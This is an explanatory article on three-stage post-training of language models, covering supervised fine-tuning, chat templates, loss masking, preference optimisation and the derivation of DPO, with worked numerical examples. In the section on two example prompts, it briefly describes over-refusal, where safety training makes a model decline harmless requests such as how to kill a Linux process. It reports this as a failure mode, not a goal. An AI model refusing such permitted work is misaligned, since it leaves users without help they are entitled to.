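# Three-stage post-training of language models: response format, preference optimisation and safety training

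## Why a base model needs further training, and what the three stages are

A large language model is a program that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers first pretrain the model by running it on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model. Post-training is all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Accounts of this process commonly describe three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to respond in the form of an answer, preference training makes the answers more helpful, and safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

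The textbook division into three stages is an idealisation. Many developers mix safety examples into the rest of the training instead of running a separate safety stage.

### A question is text to continue

A base model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, picking one and appending it, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches its length limit. This procedure treats a question like any other text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models get the fact right, but the base model keeps going because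 a list of 2006 officeholders is also a plausible continuation of the text.

A base model handles requests worse than half-finished sentences. In January 2022 the standard example was asking GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters (weights), to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same kind. This is presumably because such a line often appears in a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the user's task safely and well.

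Base models differ in how often they answer questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no formatting around them, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, and the researchers suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question followed a short preamble describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. These models could therefore already answer questions, and some "base" models have learned part of the response format before post-training begins.

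A base model that can answer a plain question may still struggle in a chat, because assistants rely on a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where system, user and assistant text begin and end. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter on the same site as Lambert's course, explains that base models have been trained with few special markers beyond those for padding and the start and end of a text. In the experiments of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompts were wrapped in a chat template.

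### InstructGPT, the 2022 model for the recipe

The classic recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors as labellers, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

The first step was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset consists of example responses, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. Labellers wrote the responses to the 12,725 prompts in the training set. They also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, partly because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a base model that did not follow them. The later steps started from the resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at a given point in training.

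The next step was to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and one marked as better. The reward model learned from such pairs to predict which response a labeller would prefer.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes responses, and the training algorithm makes those that score highly more probable. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much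 each update can change the policy. This step used 31,144 customer prompts and needed no human-written answers, because the reward model scored the responses.

A reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers, and it is reliable only on responses like those it learned from. With nothing to hold it back, PPO can drift towards responses that score well and read badly. The remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of a reference model, in this case the SFT checkpoint. For a prompt x and a response y, the training pushes up the average of

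score(x, y) − β · log [ p_new(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the SFT checkpoint loses about 2.3β from its score. When a program checks the answer instead of a reward model, the score does not become less accurate as the policy moves, and Liu and colleagues drop the penalty for that reason.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. This comparison was based on how often each model's output beat that of a third model, the 175-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint. When labellers compared InstructGPT and GPT-3 directly at equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples.

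Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had an advantage because labellers like the judges had produced its training data, or because users had written the test prompts for its earlier versions. A separate group of labellers who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and prompts written for GPT-3 gave much the same ranking. The result still measures the preference of a small group of paid contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It is not evidence that the small model could do more. On several public language benchmarks, PPO made the models worse than GPT-3, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the last step.

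None of the three steps was a safety step. The training prioritised helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and labellers prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause real harm. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), conceded that learning to follow instructions may make a model easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

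### Two lists of three

"Three stages" can therefore mean a list of jobs or a list of algorithms, and people often slide from one to the other.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | response format | helpfulness | safety |
| Algorithms, InstructGPT (2022) | SFT | reward model | PPO |
| Algorithms, Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT | DPO | RLVR |

The bottom row follows *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are open models with published recipes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and sets the reward.

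The entries in the last column do not correspond to one another. In InstructGPT, PPO optimised for the same labeller preferences that the reward model had learned, while RLVR mostly rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Neither is specific to safety, which is a stage only when the stages are listed by job. Any of the algorithms can be used for safety training. A refusal can be an example response in SFT, the preferred response in a preference pair, or the response that earns the reward in reinforcement learning. Llama 2, for instance, had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

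Current teaching material divides post-training by algorithm and gives safety no stage of its own. In Lambert's account, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, preference tuning improves whole responses, and RLVR strengthens performance on checkable questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides the same process into form, taste and judgement. Neither division makes clear where refusals come from. Part of the reason is that researchers sort methods by historical label more than by the problem in the model's behaviour that each one addresses, a habit that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*. The count of three stages is also dated as a description of the newest systems, some of which train ten or more specialist models and then combine them into one.

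### Two prompts through the textbook pipeline

The list of jobs is easiest to follow with example prompts. Ouyang and colleagues published samples from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which show responses before and after further training. The steps in between are idealised here.

The harmless prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. GPT-3 responded with three more exercises of the same form, each with a new definition and the same request. SFT should teach the model to write the requested sentence and then stop, as the labeller's demonstration did with one sentence about a lucky meeting. Preference training should then make the model favour a sentence that shows the word's meaning over one that merely contains the word. Safety training should not change the response to this prompt. In practice, InstructGPT still restated the definition the user had just given before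 offering an example about a newcomer to a city who stumbles on a good job.

The harmful prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder. The list was not a refusal, but it would not help a thief. SFT on ordinary demonstrations should make the model answer the question, and preference training that puts helpfulness first should make the answer fuller and more practical. Roughly as expected, InstructGPT gave a caveat that no method is certain, followed by a long paragraph of tips.

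For this prompt, the first two jobs make the outcome worse, because a model that can follow instructions is easier to misuse. The safety job is to replace the tips with a refusal, perhaps with a reason and an offer of legitimate help, while still answering harmless requests that look similar. Lambert's example of a harmless request is a user asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Refusing such a request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it is the typical way safety training goes too far.

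### What the base model already contains

The evidence suggests that post-training often makes an existing behaviour much more likely, rather than adding one that was missing. In 2022, OpenAI said that its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, have since raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78% by fixing only the first two tokens of each response and letting the model write the rest. A version trained with reinforcement learning reached 75%. That training had changed the policy mostly at the first two positions, by making effective openings more probable. However, the finding concerns only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base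 model, with no SFT before it, and the researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

Base models can also refuse requests before any further training. Wang and colleagues used different openings to make the same base model refuse nearly everything, refuse selectively, or comply. Even without such openings, the base models tested in *Base LLMs refuse too* declined 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both declined 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already present. LLaMA 1 7B was the exception, and its pretraining data dates from before ChatGPT's release. A plausible explanation is that newer base models learn to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web.

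Developers can also deliberately make a model safer before post-training begins. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model complied with unsafe prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model whose pretraining was designed for safety. A finished assistant's refusal is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any particular training stage unless someone has tested its base model on the same request.

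## Teaching the response format with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example conversations. Developers have to decide how to write a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which conversations to include, and which tokens the model should learn to produce.

### The chat template

A chat-trained model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training and running them. The chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into that sequence. It commonly puts a marker and the name of the role (system, user or assistant) before each message, and another marker after it.

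The markers are usually special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. When the model produces the end-of-turn marker, the software stops generating and waits for the user. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added a new token for this instead of reusing the base model's end-of-text token, which might retain a meaning from pretraining.

Templates now mark a model's reasoning as well as the turns of a conversation. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the template encloses this reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a template for an NVIDIA model in which these markers also control whether the model writes a trace. The model writes one if the assistant's turn begins with the opening marker alone, but goes straight to the answer if the turn begins with both markers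 and nothing between them, because the trace is already closed.

A tool call is text that a model writes to make an outside program do something, such as search the web or book a hotel room. In the NVIDIA template, the system message lists the available functions with their descriptions and parameters, and the model writes a function's name and the parameter values between a pair of markers. The surrounding software then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put these results in a separate "environment" role. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, they also added special tokens for the tool markers, because preliminary experiments suggested this worked better than writing the markers as ordinary text. They found it crucial to use one format across all the tool-use data.

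### From prompts to a checkpoint

Olmo 3 Think 7B, which writes reasoning traces, was fine-tuned on 2,268,468 SFT examples, almost 180 times as many as InstructGPT. Ettinger and colleagues took many of the prompts from existing public collections. A third of the examples come from a single collection of mathematics problems, almost 30% are programming tasks, and only about 4% are ordinary chats.

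The model learns to imitate responses generated by other models, whereas human labellers wrote the responses for InstructGPT. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated up to 16 solutions to each programming problem, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat prompts.

Filtering then removes responses not worth imitating. The Olmo team ran the generated code against test cases and used other programs to check whether responses obeyed explicit constraints in the prompt. They discarded unfinished traces, repetitive text and responses that mentioned other model developers. They also cut back on prompts that did not suit the model, such as requests for images.

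To choose the mixture, the team started with 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. Every category raised the score on at least one benchmark, but some lowered scores on others. Adding one set of examples with explicit constraints raised the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding chats doubled the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

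The team removed examples that overlapped heavily with benchmark questions, then trained for two passes over the remaining data at several learning rates. They compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks and informal test questions, and averaged the weights of two checkpoints to make the final one. Two million examples is no longer an unusually large set, as Yang and colleagues used about 4.4 million for competition mathematics alone.

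### The loss, and the tokens that count

At each position in a training conversation, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is a number that grows as these probabilities fall, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In SFT, developers often count only the tokens that the assistant writes, a practice known as loss masking:

loss = − Σ m_t · log p(token_t | all earlier tokens)

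Here m_t is 1 if token t belongs to the assistant's response and 0 otherwise. For one prompt x and one response y, the sum equals −log p(y | x), which is how *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss for each example.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* guide has an example in which a user asks what colour the sky is and the assistant replies that it is blue. A typical template turns this exchange into 19 tokens, assuming one token per word. The probabilities below are invented to show what the loss might look like before training.

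| Position | Token | Counts in the loss? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | opening marker, "user", line break | no | | |
| 4–9 | What, colour, is, the, sky, ? | no | | |
| 10–11 | end-of-turn marker, line break | no | | |
| 12–14 | opening marker, "assistant", line break | no | | |
| 15 | It | yes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 16 | is | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 17 | blue | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
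| 18 | . | yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 19 | end-of-turn marker | yes | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The total is about 5.3, and more than half of it comes from the end-of-turn marker. A model with these probabilities already assigns the answer a high probability but rarely stops after giving it, so training most strongly raises the probability of stopping. The masked tokens still affect the result because the model uses them to compute every later probability, but the model isn't trained to write the user's questions.

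In a longer conversation, every assistant turn can count toward the loss, including any reasoning trace or tool call inside it. If the loss covers only assistant text, tool results are excluded because an outside program produces them. When the model is in use, the software supplies the equivalent of tokens 1 to 14 and the model generates the tokens that follow.

### Whether SFT teaches more than style

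Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, a small number of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They selected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its response to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate tests with a 7-billion-parameter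 model, better and more varied examples improved the responses, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same effect token by token. They had Llama 2 Chat respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and safety warnings.

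The researchers then tried replacing fine-tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, gives the base model a general instruction and three example answers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on a set of 1,000 instructions.

Both studies are weaker evidence than they first appear. LIMA's percentages include ties, and they measure which response people preferred on mostly open-ended prompts, where a wrong answer is hard to spot. The token comparison overstates the base model's ability, because the chat model has already written the beginning of each response. A small share of tokens can also decide the outcome, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with two fixed opening tokens.

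In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

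The same researchers sorted the wrong answers by type as they added training examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full 7,500 examples. Accuracy on four kinds of task rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions of an intermediate Instruct model, one from the base model and one from a checkpoint that had already learned to write reasoning traces. The second version scored 3.3 points higher on average and 5.6 points higher on a mathematics benchmark, even though it no longer wrote traces. Something other than the trace format must have carried over. The second version also received more training overall, so the comparison does not show that the traces themselves caused the improvement.

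Others read the success of small datasets as support for the hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview in reasoning performance after SFT on only 1,000 examples. It argues that the model could already reason and that the examples taught it to write out its reasoning in explicit steps.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the weights:

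C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

Such a program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. On GSM8K, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file reached 78.4%, and much longer programs improved the score little further.

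A few hundred bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so most of the ability must come from the base model. But when the researchers started from SmolLM3 3B after its full post-training, the best score they could reach rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Format alone is unlikely to explain this gain. The developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data, and the gain covers every post-training stage, so it is unclear how much of it came from SFT. The hypothesis is well supported for format and for much of the base model's knowledge. The stronger claim, that a small set of examples brings a model close to the best it can do, fails on tasks where accuracy keeps rising with more data.

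### How format training goes wrong

Fine-tuning a model on another model's responses can teach it that model's style without giving it the same knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

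One question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The imitation model copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. When imitation fails in this way, preference ratings are high but scores on factual tests stay flat. Training on 6,000 factual questions and answers did improve accuracy on similar questions, so the failure is not inevitable. Broad imitation failed because the examples did not cover most of ChatGPT's knowledge.

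SFT can also make a model less factually accurate. If a demonstration contains a fact that the base model did not learn in pretraining, SFT still trains the model to state it. Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models learn such examples slowly, and that their tendency to state falsehoods rises linearly as they learn them.

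In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it knew. The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes through the training data, when accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 points. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed level.

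To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts. When the invented names resembled real ones, the models forgot facts about real places and people. When the names were random identifiers, they forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that the cause is interference between similar names rather than a general habit of guessing.

Two remedies worked. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier checkpoint cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts. Both remedies also helped on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak.

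In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. They split each demonstration into separate claims and asked the base model five questions about each claim. They then rewrote the responses to leave out the claims that the model could not recall consistently. They trained one Qwen3 4B model on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36% of the first model's claims and 56% of the second's. The second model did better largely because it was more cautious. It declined to answer for 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many supported claims in total.

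In a controlled version, the researchers fixed the number of examples that decline to answer and varied only the share of known claims in the rest. A model trained only on known claims declined 214 of the biographies, while one trained with half the claims unknown declined 13. Demonstrations that stay within the base model's knowledge thus seem to teach a model when to decline, which looks more like a change in habit than interference. The two studies can both be right because they measure different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, while many of the biographies concern people the model had never learned much about.

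Mistakes in the template can make a good model perform badly. Hugging Face warns that performance suffers when software adds start and end tokens to text that already has them from the template. If the software leaves out the markers that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message. If the same weights work properly once the template is corrected, the template was the problem.

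Errors in the loss mask are harder to fix because they affect the weights. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that training on assistant messages alone requires a template that marks where those messages begin and end. A forum answer, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, points out that a training run can finish normally even if the model has learned from the wrong tokens. It recommends printing the tokens included in the loss and checking that none come from the prompt. If the end-of-turn marker is left out of the loss, the model gets no training in when to stop.

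Even when the template and mask are correct, the demonstrations limit what SFT can teach. The loss treats every token in a response as correct, so training also makes mistakes in the data more probable. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point lower on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 filtered answers. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this training signal cannot teach a behaviour that the demonstrations never show. Good demonstrations can also stop helping. Olmo 3's scores fell when Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on responses from a stronger model.

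## Improving helpfulness by training on preferences

Preference training includes examples of responses to avoid, which SFT does not. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the better (chosen) response relative to the worse (rejected) one.

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even when they could not write a better one themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. It also points out that a base model is trained on both good code and common coding mistakes, and that a model should be able to identify a misconception that half of people hold without repeating it in half its answers about it. Training on comparisons helps to select which of these behaviours the model produces.

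A pair also contains information that the chosen response alone does not. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After preference training on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

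SFT moved the model towards the example response, whereas preference training moved it in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and far past both. Preference training can therefore teach a model to write better responses than those in its training data, but it can also exaggerate a trait that nobody meant to reward.

### From comparisons to a score

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

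P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model learns these scores from preference pairs. It is often a copy of the SFT checkpoint with an added layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

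loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, so the scores rank responses to one prompt but do not show whether any of them is good. The model also assumes that all labellers judge on the same scale, which may not be true in practice.

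Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises the InstructGPT objective, written here with averages:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, β again sets the weight of the penalty, and the KL term is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses that the policy itself generates.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO can do without the reward model because the best policy for this objective has an exact formula. The derivation has four steps.

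1. For a given prompt, define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the policy that maximises the objective.

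2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

   Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical.

3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.

4. Replace π* with the policy in training, π, and apply the reward-model loss:

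   loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The last line contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. The policy's implied reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training began.

The result is exact only in the ideal case where the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' preferences and there is enough data to learn them. In practice, the two methods can produce different policies. PPO scores new responses as the policy changes, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

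Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the DPO summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, they chose DPO 58% of the time. SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not improve significantly on the starting checkpoint.

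### One preference pair in numbers

The example below uses the earlier prompt, which asks for a sentence containing "serendipity". The chosen response shows what the word means, while the rejected one merely contains it. The log-probabilities are invented, and β is 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried. The margin is β times the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

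| | log p, chosen | log p, rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Margin | σ(margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | −24 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −23 | −24 | +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Outcome B | −26 | −32 | −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

At the SFT checkpoint, the rejected sentence is about 55 times (e⁴) as probable as the chosen one. This gap does not affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference. In outcome A, the chosen sentence has become more probable and the rejected one much less probable, so the chosen sentence is now 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

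The size of each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.38 in outcome A. A pair that the policy already orders correctly therefore changes the policy less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

Outcome B has the lowest loss of the three because the probability of the rejected sentence has fallen further than that of the chosen sentence, even though the chosen sentence is about seven times less probable than it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be worse than either sentence, and the loss for this pair is not affected by how good those responses are.

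### Where the pairs come from

People made the comparisons for both InstructGPT and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Human judgements are noisy. In one of the summary comparisons by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with one another 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions. A model judge can therefore be about as reliable as another person, although GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless its instructions mentioned concision.

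Tülu 3 used GPT-4o as a judge to score a pool of models' responses to 271,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. Geng and colleagues estimated that the judging cost about $10,000.

They then tried delta learning, which uses neither a judge nor strong models. A larger model writes every chosen response, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Choosing by model size is crude, but it matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it could write itself.

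The main test started from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average to 63.4. Training it on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which used stronger responses scored by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers in the first set of pairs, averaged only 57.5, well below the model trained on them.

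Geng and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space. The better teacher points closer to the truth than the worse one, so the difference between them also points partly towards the truth, even when both teachers are poor. The teachers' remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm at first, but the student learns them if training goes on too long. The proof does not cover language models, though it offers an intuition for them.

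A larger difference helps only up to a point. With 21 datasets built from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the gains grew until the average difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, as in outcome B. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

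### Strong traces and weak traces in Olmo 3

Most developers of reasoning models had left out preference training, but Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3 Think after training on demonstrations stopped improving the model. They used reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B both as demonstrations for more SFT and as the chosen responses in DPO, with traces from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected responses.

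| | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen traces | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected traces | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, development SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| The checkpoint after more SFT | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
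| The checkpoint after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, one of them the score for following instructions. The Olmo team attributes the SFT result to the traces being weaker than the data the model had already learned from, but this is a conjecture. The experiment also doesn't test learning from two weak teachers, since Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the checkpoint. It does show that traces that don't help as demonstrations can still be useful in a comparison.

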